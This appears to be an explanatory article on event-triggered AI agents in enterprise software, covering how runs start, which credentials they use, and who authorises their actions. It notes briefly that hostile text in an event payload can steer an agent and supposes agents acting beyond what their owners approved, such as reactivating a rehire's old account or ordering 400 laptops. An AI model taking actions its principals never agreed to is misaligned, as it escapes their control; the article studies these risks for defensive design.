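# Event-triggered AI agents in enterprise systems: who authorises actions when no user prompted them

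## What is an event-triggered agent, and how does a run start without a user?

An event-triggered agent is an AI agent that starts work when something happens in a computer system or at a set time, rather than when a person types a request. A company might run one that reacts to new entries in its personnel database and another that reacts when a check on its website fails. Vendors also sell such agents as "ambient" or "autonomous" agents. Most of the technology is the same as in a chat assistant. But a chat assistant has a user who makes the request, whose access rights can limit what the assistant does, and who reads the answer. A run started by an event may have no such user.

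### The terms

Willison (2025), in *Agents*, cites the writer Chip Huyen's workable definition of an agent as a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, that plans how to do a task and then keeps calling tools until it reaches its goal. A tool is a function in other software that the model can call, for instance to search a log or create an account. Huyen separates tools that only read from tools that write. Only a write tool changes the other system, so an account created by mistake exists until someone deletes it. A run is one complete execution of this loop, from the first message to the last tool call.

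An event is a change that a system records, such as a new row in a table or a measurement that crosses a threshold. The event payload is the message that describes the event to the agent when the run starts. Standing instructions are directions someone wrote in advance for what the agent should do whenever a given event arrives.

A credential proves an identity to a system. It can be a password or a token, which is a long string that software presents instead of a password. Authentication checks who is acting, and authorisation checks what that identity may do. If an agent presents a token to the personnel database, authentication establishes whose token it is, and authorisation determines whether that identity may read the salary column. In everyday use, authorisation also means that a person with the power to decide approved the action. A database can easily allow an action that nobody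 approved, because it checks only whether the identity has the right permissions.

### Two hypothetical agents

Two invented cases serve as examples from here on. Neither is a real deployment, though both resemble things that vendors document.

The first is a new-starter agent. Someone in human resources (HR) saves a record for a new employee, and the payload carries the person's name, job title, department, manager and start date, plus a free-text notes field. The standing instructions tell the agent to set up whatever accounts the job requires. Its tools can create an account, add the account to groups, assign a software licence, order a laptop and email the manager. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes a milder version, in which the agent sends a welcome message when a new team member arrives. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2025) mentions an agent that orders equipment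 when an employee joins.

The second agent investigates production exceptions, the errors that programs in live, customer-facing systems raise when they cannot continue normally. For example, when an online shop's payment service starts raising exceptions, the monitoring system sends an alert with the error message, the service name, the time, and a stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the failure. The agent then looks for the root cause. It searches the telemetry (the logs, metrics and other records that running systems produce), reads source code and configuration, looks up recent deployments, and writes its findings into the incident ticket.

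### One run, step by step

Microsoft's customers build agents in Copilot Studio, largely by writing instructions in plain language. The product's documentation describes a run from start to finish.

Much of the work comes before any event. As Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* sets out, the author picks a trigger from a library, signs in to the system that the trigger will watch, and sets the conditions under which it fires, such as which table to watch. The author also decides what the payload contains, and separately defines the actions that the agent can take. Until the author publishes the agent, nothing happens automatically: to test it, the author has to cause a real event and then choose the resulting payload by hand. After publication the agent reacts every time. A run then goes like this:

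1. The trigger registers that the event has occurred.
2. The trigger sends the payload to the agent through a connector, an adapter between Copilot Studio and the other system. The payload arrives as a message, much as a user's typed words would in a chat, and Microsoft counts it as a message for billing.
3. The model reads the payload together with its instructions and chooses one or more of the actions that the author defined. It also fills in the inputs for each action from the information it has.
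4. The actions run, and an activity page keeps a step-by-step record for the author.

The payload is JSON (a common format for structured data) or plain text, and the author can include instructions in it as well as data. For a trigger on changed database rows, the default text is "Use content from Body", followed by the row. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that looks for duplicate accounts. The payload tells it to look for duplicate names in the table, and the agent's general instructions tell it to create a to-do task if it finds one. The agent's behaviour depends on both texts, and Microsoft warns that conflicts between them can produce errors or unexpected results.

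Runs can also fail where a chat would not. If an action needs a login that the agent lacks, the agent asks the user for credentials, and the session stops because no user is there to reply. Microsoft therefore tells authors to set up every action in advance with a login that works unattended. In the documented set-up, that login is the author's own. Microsoft also advises keeping a sequence below 15 consecutive actions because longer ones can be unreliable.

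In the new-starter case, the message that starts the run is a database record with a short instruction attached. The person in HR who saved the record may not know that the agent exists.

### Webhooks, polling and schedules

An event can trigger a run through a webhook or polling. With a webhook, the source system sends a message to the receiving software's dedicated web address as soon as an event occurs. With polling, the receiving software checks the source at intervals for anything new. A schedule instead starts a run at a set time, whether or not anything has changed.

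Microsoft's *Triggers*, a training unit for its older automation product Power Automate, explains that the current connector to Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, has changes pushed to it, whereas an older connector polled for them. The person building the automation cannot see which method a trigger uses. Scheduling and polling overlap, since a scheduled run that fetches everything new since the previous run is a form of polling. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) notes that many agents work this way. The choice of method affects delay and cost. A trigger that recurs every ten minutes starts 144 runs a day, and most of them may find nothing to do.

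Someone also has to decide what counts as an event. Power Automate lets the flow's author choose which columns to watch for changes and which rows to include. If the new-starter agent's trigger covers modified records as well as new ones and has no such filter, correcting the spelling of a surname also starts a run. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, sets narrower conditions for its investigation agent. According to Datadog's *Investigate Issues*, a run starts when a monitor enters the alert state, but not on a warning, a repeat notification or a test.

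An event can also feed into a run that is already under way. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells an agent that investigates incidents. AWS's *Autonomous incident response* describes a triage step in which the agent compares each new incident with the investigations active in a look-back window, typically 20 minutes. If an AI-based analysis finds a related investigation, that investigation receives a "steering message" with the new incident's details, and no separate run starts. For the payment service, a second alert could redirect an investigation that the first one began.

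People can start investigations by hand in both the Datadog and AWS products, so "event-triggered" is a better label for a run than for a product. In AWS's customer examples, high-severity alarms automatically start investigations at the note-taking company Granola, while staff at the restaurant-software company Zenchef pasted their problem into the agent themselves.

### What changes when a model chooses the action

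Software has long reacted to events without supervision. Microsoft's *Power Automate Glossary* describes a typical rule that uploads a file to OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, when an email arrives with the file attached. Rules can branch, so a rule-based version of the new-starter process could add sales staff to one group and engineers to another. But a person writes each branch, and the same record in the same conditions always takes the same path.

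An agent's author supplies a set of actions and some instructions, and during the run the model chooses which actions to take, how many, in what order, and with what inputs. Suppose the new-starter agent has five tools and makes one to three calls in a run. That allows 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sequences, before counting what the model writes into each call. An author can test a handful of these. Because a language model's output can vary between runs, a successful test does not guarantee the same result for the same record next month.

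The payload's role also changes, which is probably the larger difference. A rule copies the notes field or compares it with a fixed value, while a model interprets the text. If the note says the new employee will join the Lisbon project on day one, the agent can add them to the right group even though nobody wrote a rule about Lisbon. For the same reason, hostile text in a payload can steer the run.

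The set of actions available to the agent stays fixed. A Copilot Studio agent cannot make up a new action, and an investigating agent that can only read and write to a ticket cannot restart the payment service, whatever it concludes. How much this restricts an agent depends on how broad the actions are. According to Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent, its product for investigating incidents (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live systems running), includes a component that writes and runs Python programs. A tool like that can perform a very large number of different actions.

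The flexibility is more useful for investigating faults than for setting up accounts, because nobody can write down in advance the steps for finding an unknown fault. Datadog describes its agent as forming hypotheses about the cause, querying telemetry to test them and choosing the next step based on the results, until it reaches a conclusion or marks the case inconclusive. For account setup, a table of job titles and groups would cover most new starters, and Microsoft itself recommends rule-based "agent flows" over what it calls a "self-assembling agent" where a process needs consistency and control.

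Help Net Security's *Microsoft turns Copilot Studio into an AI agent control center* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio's workflows follow fixed steps, but that a workflow's author can insert an "agent node" at any point to let a model make a decision. An auditor who sees "workflow" on a diagram can therefore no longer assume that a person fixed every step.

### How the products arrived

Microsoft (2024) announced its autonomous triggers on 21 October 2024, describing agents that respond to signals from business systems without human input and make "dynamic plans on the fly". A public preview followed at its Ignite conference that November, and general release in March 2025. *What's new in Copilot Studio* for November 2024 describes an agent that starts when a new row appears in a table in SAP business software. The agent summarises a case, looks up the responsible employee and emails that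 person the relevant documents.

Harrison Chase, chief executive of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, introduced the term "ambient agents" on 14 January 2025. He used it for agents that monitor a stream of events and act on them, possibly on several at once. In a later talk, Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, he added that such agents can take longer and call more tools than a chatbot, because nobody is waiting for a reply, and that thousands can run at the same time. He also stressed that ambient does not mean fully autonomous. His own email assistant, for example, drafts replies for him to approve. Some vendors now use "ambient" and "autonomous" almost interchangeably, which obscures this distinction.

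Agents that investigate incidents came onto the market over the following year or so. Datadog announced its agent at its 2025 conference (Green, Tai and Bujnowski, *Meet the new Bits Investigation*). Azure SRE Agent became generally available on 10 March 2026, according to *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release*, a post by Microsoft employee dchelupati (2026). InfoQ (2026) reported the general release of AWS DevOps Agent in April, and AWS has since renamed it AWS Ops Agent. On 30 April WRITER (2026), which sells agents for office work, added triggers for finished sales calls, calendar events and new files. WRITER called event-based triggers "a fundamental shift" in its press release. By then Microsoft's event-based triggers had been public for 18 months, and WRITER had released its own triggers for Gmail, Slack and webhooks earlier in the year.

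Copilot Studio has changed since Microsoft documented the run described above. Collab365's *Microsoft rebuilds Copilot Studio for multi-step agents* dates the rebuilt version to 9 June 2026 and notes that older agents continue alongside it. A Microsoft notice that itelio reposted announced a preview from 30 July that lets authors manage triggers inside Copilot Studio and run them on an end user's credentials. Triggers built on Power Automate keep working as before.

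Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (August 2026) reports that the company has used the agent internally on over 3,000 services and more than 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. These are the vendor's own figures, and "up to 50%" is a maximum, not an average, but they do show that unattended runs are already routine in at least one very large company.

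The newest product, Microsoft's Autopilot, extends the idea from a company's systems to the individual employee. Announced on 17 November 2026, it is a personal agent that watches Teams channels, follows up emails and works on a project for days or weeks towards goals its user set at the start. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026) reports that it is in early access, at first for some customers in the United States. The user does not prompt each piece of work, but can choose whether Autopilot must ask before important steps.

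## Whose permissions does the agent use when no user is present?

When an agent calls another system, that system checks the permissions of the identity the agent presents. In a chat, that can be the user's identity. When an event starts the run, the company has to supply an identity another way. It can give the agent its own identity and permissions, or let it use maker credentials, which are the access rights of the person who built the agent. A user can also consent in advance to the agent using their rights while they are away.

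### Workday's two modes

Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, documents the difference between attended and unattended runs unusually clearly. Its *Agent Security* describes two modes. In delegate mode, the agent acts for a user who has asked for something, such as a day off. In ambient mode, an event or a schedule starts the agent, which acts as itself.

Each agent has an account that Workday calls an Agent System User, or two if it works in both modes. Workday creates the account when an administrator enables the agent's skills, but the account stays disabled until someone activates the agent. Workday also generates a cryptographic key pair. The agent proves its identity with the private key, which is kept in a credential store, and Workday's authorisation server has the matching public key.

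In delegate mode, Workday first checks whether the user belongs to a group that the company has allowed to use the skill. It then checks the user's ordinary permissions for the data or task, down to individual fields. In Workday's example, only recruiters may use a skill for creating job requisitions, so other employees cannot use it even if they have permission to create requisitions by hand.

In ambient mode there is no user, so neither check applies. An administrator assigns the agent's own security group to the policies that govern particular data and processes. Workday then evaluates each call "solely against the agent's permissions".

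It helps to write this as sets. Let U be the set of things the user may do and A the set of things the agent may do. The agent's effective permissions E, meaning what it can in fact do in a given run, are then:

- Delegate mode: E = U ∩ A
- Ambient mode: E = A

The symbol ∩ stands for what two sets have in common. In delegate mode, an administrator who gives the agent too many permissions does limited damage, because the agent still cannot do anything for a user that the user could not do. In ambient mode, the agent is limited only by the permissions the administrator chose for A, which is why Workday advises granting the minimum access that the agent's skills need.

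ServiceNow, which sells software for IT departments and help desks, applies a similar intersection to roles. An agent that runs as a "Dynamic user" gets only the invoking user's roles that are also on the agent's own list. ServiceNow calls this role masking. According to Chen, a ServiceNow employee, "Dynamic user" is the default, and the alternative is a separate type of account for the agent.

### A clerk who cannot create accounts

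Suppose a clerk in HR may read and edit employee records but has no permission to create accounts. The new-starter agent may read the same records, create accounts, add them to groups and assign licences. Then:

- U = {read record, edit record}
- A = {read record, create account, add to group, assign licence}
- U ∩ A = {read record}

If the clerk asked the agent for a new account in delegate mode, the request would fail, because creating accounts is not in U ∩ A. But if the clerk saves a new employee's record and the agent runs in ambient mode, E = A and the agent creates the account. Every permission check worked as designed. The personnel system checked that the clerk may edit records, and the company's user directory checked that the agent may create accounts, but neither checked whether the clerk may create accounts.

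The company often wants this, because otherwise HR clerks would need administrator rights over the directory, or every new starter would have to wait for an administrator. Older rule-based software for setting up accounts works the same way. But these points don't establish whether anyone authorised the new account.

It is harder to determine how much the clerk can influence what the agent does. If the agent chooses groups by job title, a clerk who types "payroll manager" gives the new account access to payroll. Let R be the set of actions that the clerk can bring about by writing some record. R is a subset of A, and the clerk's total reach is U ∪ R. If a fixed table maps job titles to groups, an administrator can work out R by reading the table. If a model also interprets the free-text notes, nobody can list R with confidence. A security review should then cautiously assume that R = A and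 treat everyone who can write to the record as if they had all of the agent's permissions.

In practice, an agent's permissions are spread over several systems. An agent that sets up accounts for new employees might read from a personnel system such as Workday and write to the company directory, and each system checks only the identity it receives. Limiting the agent's access in Workday therefore does not limit which accounts it can create in the directory.

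The agent that investigates production exceptions may have no U, because a failing payment service can trigger it without involving a person whose permissions could limit the investigation. The company could use the on-call engineer's permissions as U, but only if the engineer starts the run or has consented to it beforehand.

### How the agent gets a token

Workday and Microsoft both rely on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to a system. The software proves its identity to an authorisation server and receives an access token. It then presents the token to the system it needs to use, which allows or refuses requests based on the token's contents.

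OAuth has several procedures, called flows, for obtaining a token. In the client-credentials flow, the software presents only its own credential. In the on-behalf-of flow, it also presents a token from a user who has signed in. Workday uses the on-behalf-of flow for delegate mode. In ambient mode, the agent authenticates with its own account and no user takes part.

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, adds a layer to both flows. An agent identity is the account with which an agent accesses other systems, and a blueprint is the template from which a company creates agent identities. As Microsoft explains, the blueprint holds the credentials, and the agent identities have none of their own. When an agent runs without a user, Microsoft has developers use the client-credentials flow like this:

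1. The agent's software sends Entra the blueprint's credential and specifies which agent identity it wants to use.
2. Entra returns an exchange token, whose only use is to obtain another token.
3. The software sends the exchange token back to Entra, this time as the agent identity, and asks for access to a particular system. That might be Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to a company's Microsoft 365 data.
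4. Entra returns an access token for that system, and the software presents it with each call.

No user takes part in any of these steps. An administrator granted the agent identity its permissions beforehand. If the administrator grants more permissions later, the agent has to request a new token before they take effect.

The on-behalf-of flow starts with a person. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* sets it out as follows:

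1. The user signs in to an application, such as a chat window, which obtains a user token meant for the agent's blueprint.
2. The application passes the user token to the agent's software.
3. The software uses the blueprint's credential to get an exchange token, as above.
4. Acting as the agent identity, it sends Entra both the exchange token and the user token.
5. Entra confirms that both tokens belong to the same blueprint and that the exchange token is for this agent. It then returns an access token for the target system.

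Entra rejects a user token issued for another service, such as Microsoft Graph, so an agent cannot exchange just any user token it finds for wider access.

Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, writing for the security company Semperis, ran both flows with the same test agent and decoded the resulting access tokens. They had given the agent one permission of its own, to read all user profiles, and one to use on a user's behalf, to read all groups.

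| Field in the token | Agent alone | On behalf of a user |
|---|---|---|
| `oid` (the account) | The agent identity | The user |
| `appid` (the software) | The agent identity | The agent identity |
| Permissions | `roles`: User.Read.All | `scp`: Group.Read.All |

The `roles` field lists the agent's own permissions. The `scp` (scope) field lists what the agent may do as the user, within the limits of the user's own rights. So a system that receives one of these tokens can normally tell whether an agent is acting alone or for a user.

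However, some services, such as mailboxes, work only with user accounts, so Microsoft lets a company pair an agent identity with its own user account. According to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, such an account can have a mailbox, appear in the organisation chart and receive mentions in Teams. It cannot have a password, and it is exempt from multi-factor authentication, the extra proof of identity that a person gives when signing in. When Vasilevitzky and Elkabas decoded a token for an account of this kind, its type was "user" and its permissions were in `scp`, just as for a human. Only the account's ID showed that the user was the agent itself. A reviewer who takes "user" to mean that a person was involved would therefore be mistaken.

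### Maker credentials in Copilot Studio

In Copilot Studio, actions in an unattended run normally use the login of the agent's author, and Microsoft states that the established event triggers can use only that login too. If an IT administrator builds the new-starter agent this way, each call to the directory uses that administrator's account.

Let M be the set of actions the maker may take and T the set of actions the maker has given the agent as tools. The agent can take only the actions in both sets, so E = M ∩ T. As in ambient mode, the clerk's permissions don't affect E. But an administrator can choose A to suit the agent's job, while M depends on what the maker needs for their own work.

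Maker credentials also create a risk when people chat with the same agent. Microsoft warns that users might be able to reach data or prompt actions through the author's credentials, and authors see a reminder of this before they publish. If the company has shared the new-starter agent with HR, the clerk could ask for an account in a chat, without saving a record, and the agent could create it with the administrator's rights. In Workday's delegate mode, the same request would fail.

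Microsoft's *New and improved* reports that Copilot Studio has automatically created an Entra agent identity for every new agent since July 2026. However, Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* shows that new agents mostly do not run on their own permissions. The permissions on the agent identity cover which connectors the agent may call, but do not grant access to the mail or files behind those connectors. Entra enforces these permissions at run time only when the agent runs in Teams. In other channels, the connectors still use their existing logins.

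For an unattended run outside Teams, an administrator can look up the agent's identity in Entra and see which connectors it uses. But if a connector signs in as the maker, the maker's rights still determine what the agent can reach. The list of connectors can also be incomplete, because custom connectors and some other kinds of tool do not add permissions to the agent identity. Microsoft has a preview feature that is closer to Workday's ambient mode. To access data in Dataverse, an agent needs its own user account, and administrators assign security roles to that account.

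Administrators can also block maker credentials altogether, which Microsoft allows by default alongside end-user credentials. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) lists preventing unauthorised access to sensitive systems as one reason for the feature. If an administrator turns maker credentials off, every tool in every affected agent immediately requires the end user to sign in. Agents that run on events or schedules then fail because no user is present to sign in, and Microsoft states that "[a]ll agent triggers must involve an active user."

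A company that depends on these triggers can either keep its unattended agents and accept that they use their makers' rights, or remove the risk and lose the agents. A notice that itelio reposted gave 30 October 2025 as the control's general release date, and a later one from itelio gave 25 August 2026. A narrower feature, due in preview from 24 July 2026 according to another itelio notice, may be easier to accept. It stops makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities, including maker credentials. That would deal with the clerk's chat, but the agent would still use the administrator's rights when a record arrives.

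### A user's stored consent

Access tokens expire, usually within hours. To keep working after that, software can store a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. Microsoft supports refresh tokens for background operations that continue under a user's authorisation.

Suppose the manager of a sales team signs in once and allows the new-starter agent to order laptops for her. Weeks later, a clerk saves a record late in the evening. The agent exchanges the manager's refresh token for an access token and places the order with her rights. If P is the set of things the manager may do, then E = P ∩ A. This resembles delegate mode in that the agent cannot exceed the manager's permissions. But the clerk caused the event, and the clerk's permissions are still not part of the intersection, so it does not stop the agent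 from doing something the clerk may not do.

It is also not entirely clear how far the user has consented. Microsoft states that the user controls which rights to delegate to an agent identity. But *Agent OAuth flows* explains that users get an error if they try to use the normal consent screen for an individual agent identity. Instead, an administrator approves the permissions on the blueprint, and its agent identities inherit them. For such an agent, the "user's consent" may be an administrator's decision for everyone, followed by the user signing in.

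Microsoft has announced this arrangement for Copilot Studio twice. In the earlier notice, MC1066888, which Ferreira reproduces in *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation*, Microsoft promised general release on 2 June 2025. The maker would publish and share an agent, and each user would then configure and enable it to run on their own credentials. The preview Microsoft announced for 30 July 2026 appears to be the same capability.

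Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Share Autonomous Agents to End Users (Run-Only)* (2026) lists the preview for August 2026 and general release for January 2027, and notes that previously only makers could use and manage autonomous agents. The 2025 release therefore probably did not happen as announced, and anyone relying on MC1066888 alone would misjudge what Copilot Studio could do over the following year.

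The preview does not change existing Power Automate triggers, which presumably still use the maker's credentials. It is also unclear whether the new triggers resolve the dilemma over blocking maker credentials. Under the block, Microsoft requires a live sign-in for each tool call, and its page on the block lists no exception for the new triggers.

### Excess privilege

An agent with its own identity has the best chance of having only the permissions it needs, but somebody still has to limit them. In 2026, the security firm Compass Security tested how far Entra would stop an administrator from giving an agent identity too much access. Microsoft blocks some of the most powerful directory roles, including Global Administrator. But Entra allowed 944 of the 1,041 permissions the firm tried to assign, including a few about as powerful as ones it blocked. The firm found no restrictions on roles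 for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, so an agent identity could hold the Owner role there.

Excess permissions can also be hard to see. An agent identity can inherit permissions from its blueprint, and Compass Security found that these do not appear when an administrator lists the identity's own permissions. To find everything the agent is permitted to do, the administrator has to check both what the blueprint allows its agents to inherit and what the company has granted.

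When an agent runs with its maker's credentials, its tools determine how much of the maker's access it can use. For example, an IT administrator might be able to perform 40 kinds of operation in the directory, while the new-starter agent needs only four. If the agent's tools cover only those four operations, it cannot use the administrator's other rights. If the administrator adds a general tool that accepts any directory command, the agent can perform all 40. Narrow tools are harder to specify for the agent that investigates exceptions, because its maker does not know in advance which logs or settings will matter. A senior engineer who builds it may give it a tool that can read nearly everything the engineer can read.

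Stored consent has a similar weakness if the user is senior. The agent that orders laptops for the sales manager is safe only if its scopes are narrow, because she may be able to approve contracts or read her team's salaries.

### When the maker leaves

An agent with its own identity keeps its permissions when its maker leaves the organisation, so the new-starter agent can go on creating accounts. The process isn't interrupted, but an agent that nobody needs any more can also keep its access until someone remembers to revoke it. Entra records a human sponsor for each agent partly for this reason.

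With maker credentials, the agent depends on an employee's account. If the company disables that account on the maker's last day, the agent loses the login it acts with, and new starters may arrive to find they have no accounts. The company might keep the old account open so that the agent continues to work, but this would leave an active account, possibly with administrator rights, that belongs to someone who no longer works there.

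Problems can also arise when the maker changes jobs. If the maker moves from IT support to managing the whole directory, the maker's permissions expand, and an agent with a general tool gains new powers although nobody has edited it. A move to marketing could instead remove permissions that the agent needs. A manager who approves the maker's new access rights is also changing the agent's, probably without realising it.

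Under stored consent, the agent should stop running on the sales manager's behalf when she leaves and the company closes her account. It can continue for other managers who have enabled it. This arrangement is the easiest to reason about, but it fits poorly with work that belongs to the whole company. For example, setting up accounts for new starters should not depend on whether one particular manager still works there.

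### What a stolen credential opens

The damage from a theft depends on which credential is stolen. An access token works only until it expires. In delegate mode, tokens last up to 60 minutes for Workday's own agents and four hours for other companies' agents, and customers cannot shorten the four-hour lifetime. The key an agent uses to obtain tokens is more valuable because a thief can use it repeatedly. In delegate mode, Workday also requires a user's token in the exchange, so the agent's key alone is not enough. Ambient mode involves no user token, so whoever controls the agent's credential can do everything in A.

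Entra's design reduces the number of credentials a company has to protect but makes each one more valuable to an attacker. As Compass Security notes, someone who steals a blueprint's credential may be able to act as any agent identity under it. Microsoft normally limits a blueprint to 250 identities. If the new-starter agent shared a blueprint with an agent that manages cloud servers, a leak from one project could expose the other. Microsoft recommends managed identities, whose credentials Azure stores and rotates automatically. It advises against using client secrets, which are effectively passwords, in production.

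Copilot Studio is better protected on this point. Microsoft controls the blueprint for Copilot Studio agents, and even a customer's own administrators cannot generate tokens with it. An attacker who obtained one of these agent identities could not use its connector permissions to call Microsoft Graph or Outlook directly, because every call has to go through the connector platform, which applies the company's policies.

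The weak point is the maker's own account, because an attacker who takes it over gets all of M, including permissions the maker never gave to the agent. The same is true of any employee's account, but maker credentials give the company a reason to leave broad rights on an account that a person also uses for email and everyday work, where phishing is a constant risk.

A stolen refresh token exposes one user's data, within the agent's scopes. In Entra, the token is not enough on its own, because the software must also present an exchange token, which it can get only with the blueprint's credential. This protects users if a database of refresh tokens leaks, but much less if an attacker takes over the agent's server, which needs access to both the refresh tokens and the credential. The attacker could then act for every user who has enabled the agent, even when none of them is at work.

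## Who authorised the action if nobody asked for it?

When an HR clerk saves a record and the new-starter agent creates an account, every permission check can pass even though nobody at the company decided that the account should exist.

"Authorised" can mean that someone gave the agent permission to create accounts, that someone told it to create them when a record arrives, or that someone considered and approved this particular account for this person. In a chat, these usually happen together. A technician who types "create an account for Maria Lopes" gives the instruction and approves that account, and in delegate mode the technician's own permissions also limit the agent. In an event-triggered run, an administrator may have granted the permission in March and the maker may have written the instructions in April, but there may be nobody to approve the specific account when the record arrives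 in September.

Permission, instruction and approval can each exist without the others. If an agent can delete accounts but its instructions mention only creating them, it has a permission that nobody told it to use. If its instructions call for ordering a laptop but it has no access to the ordering system, it lacks the permission to follow them. A manager can also approve payroll access for one employee by email, even if neither the agent's permissions nor its instructions cover it.

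The agent cannot authorise the action itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal, which something outside the model has to allow or refuse.

### Standing authorisation

Standing authorisation is permission that someone gives once, in advance, for a class of future actions. With a direct debit, for example, a customer agrees once that the electricity company may collect what is due each month, and each bill sets the amount. Similarly, HR's records determine how many accounts the new-starter agent creates and for whom.

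Such an authorisation is only as good as its author's view of the class. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization envelope" for a structured document that sets out the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation, so that software can check them. An instruction like "triage these tickets", they point out, gives a goal and leaves the model to work out the actions. "Set up whatever accounts the job requires" has the same weakness. An envelope for the new-starter agent might contain these terms:

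- one account per employee record, for start dates within the next 60 days
- groups only from a list of 12 that HR and IT have agreed
- no more than 20 new starters a day
- no handing of the task to other agents
- expiry on 31 December

Someone who signs this knows roughly what they are agreeing to, while someone who signs the one-line goal agrees to whatever the model later determines a job requires.

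### Who could have given it

The maker has the best claim to have given the instruction. The maker chose the trigger, wrote the text and picked the tools, and so knows more than anyone about what the agent should do. But an IT engineer who writes "add the account to the groups for the job" usually has no authority to decide who gets into the payroll system. The maker also knew nothing about this employee. If the agent uses the maker's credentials, the directory's log may record the maker as the account's creator, which can easily be mistaken for approval.

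The administrator who granted access had the authority to do so, and decided that this agent may create accounts. The permission is not tied to a purpose, so it covers an account for someone who does not exist as well as one for a new colleague. The administrator may never have read the agent's instructions, and the agent's maker may be able to change them the next day without asking.

Activation, called publication in Copilot Studio, is the last human step before the agent starts reacting to events. The instructions and permissions both exist by then, so this may be the best single moment to give a standing authorisation, if the person activating the agent judges them together. A release engineer who activates it while working through a list of 30 changes has only confirmed that it is ready to run, but the log entry is the same as if they had judged the instructions and permissions.

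The business owner, here the head of HR operations, can decide as a matter of policy that new employees get standard accounts without individual approval. But the owner often doesn't know enough about the agent, and may have agreed to a one-page description without seeing the list of tools. Suppose the owner had only permanent staff in mind, but the maker's trigger also fires for contractors. The agent then has instructions and permission to create the contractors' accounts, but nobody with the power to decide that contractors should get them has done so. Adding the owner's name to a "sponsor" field afterwards does not supply that decision.

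The remaining candidate is whoever caused the event. The clerk is the only candidate who knew about this employee on the day, but decided only to save a record, perhaps without knowing that the agent exists. The company could change this by telling clerks that saving a record also requests a standard account, and that they are entitled to make such requests. This would not work for the agent that investigates production exceptions when a failing payment service causes the event, because no person decided to do anything that could count as a request.

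None of these people did everything that a technician does by typing a request. The case for authorisation is strongest when the business owner decided on a class of actions and the maker and administrator built an agent that stays within it. The problem is actions that the agent's effective permissions allow but that nobody with the power to decide has agreed to. The company can reduce the number of such actions by removing tools and permissions, or by showing the owner what the agent can do and asking whether they accept it.

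### A mistake, a bulk import and a rehire

Suppose the clerk enters a record for a candidate who turned the job down, and the agent creates an account for that person. If the owner authorised accounts for "people who join the company", the authorisation doesn't cover this account. It does if the owner authorised accounts for "people with a record in the personnel system", and the mistake is then in the data entry. Software can enforce only the second version, because the agent has access to the records but not to the facts behind them.

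An owner who accepts the second version also accepts some wrong accounts, three a year if there are 600 records and one in 200 has an error. That may be reasonable when an administrator can disable an account in a minute. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among the features of a task that affect how strictly to control it, and gives an external email as an example of an irreversible action. The owner might therefore let the agent create the account from the record alone, but hold back any email to the candidate's private address until someone has checked it.

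In a bulk import, each action can be fine while the total is something nobody agreed to. Say the company takes over a smaller firm, and an HR data specialist imports 400 records. The agent runs once for each record and orders 400 laptops at £1,000 each, for a total of £400,000. The owner had agreed to laptops for about 12 new starters a week, or £12,000 a week, and most of the 400 people probably have laptops already. The specialist knew how many records there were, but may not have known that each one would lead to an order.

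Surapani and colleagues say an authorisation check should consider how many times an agent has already acted, and they suggest maximum-use limits. With the limit of 20 new starters a day, the agent would have spent £20,000 on Tuesday, and 380 records would have waited for someone to review them. The counter has to be outside the model for the limit to work.

The third case is a record for a rehired employee who left two years ago after a disciplinary investigation. Their old account is disabled but still belongs to all its former groups. The agent's instructions don't mention rehires, so it could create a second account or reactivate the old one with all its former access. A technician would probably ring HR. Shajari (2026) observes in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that employees sometimes hold back from actions they are formally allowed to take,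 and that organisations cannot assume an agent will do the same. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from organisation theory, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. They want agents to recognise when a request is ambiguous in its context and ask a person.

A standing authorisation can cover cases its author did not foresee. Companies use a model partly to handle such cases, and hardly anyone would object if the agent added a new employee to the Lisbon project's group because the notes mentioned Lisbon. A more workable test than foresight is whether the owner would recognise the action as an example of what they agreed to. Adding the employee to the Lisbon group probably passes this test, but reactivating the account probably doesn't.

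But reasonable people can disagree about what an owner would have said, and the agent has to guess during the run. An instruction to stop and open a ticket when in doubt helps only if the model classifies the case as doubtful. A fixed check for an existing account in the same name is more reliable, but it catches only a problem that somebody anticipated.

### Does every action need a user behind it?

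Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, take the strict view that agents must function only with a user's delegation. They build this into an access-control system that stores who may do what as a graph of relationships. An agent gets access to a resource only if all of the following are true:

1. Some human may access the resource under the company's ordinary rules.
2. An unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from that human to the agent.
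3. The agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource.

In Ibrahim and Li's example, Bob, who may view a folder, delegates that access to an agent for one hour. The agent loses access when the hour ends or someone removes its session. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under stated assumptions about the company's existing rules, no agent can get access without a human who has that access and delegated it.

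The checks are also fast. The two researchers added their scheme to synthetic models of Google Drive and Slack on OpenFGA, an open-source access-control engine. In the largest Drive model, with about 786,000 relationships, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, up from 5.3. The mean more than doubled, so a minority of checks became much slower.

This view is attractive because an agent never has authority of its own. If the only administrator who delegated to the new-starter agent loses the right to create accounts, the agent loses it too, and nobody has to remember to revoke it. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for agents that trade or make payments on open networks. A time-limited delegation would tie each agent's actions to a responsible human. The case for a named human is stronger there than inside one company, because those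 networks have no trusted intermediary.

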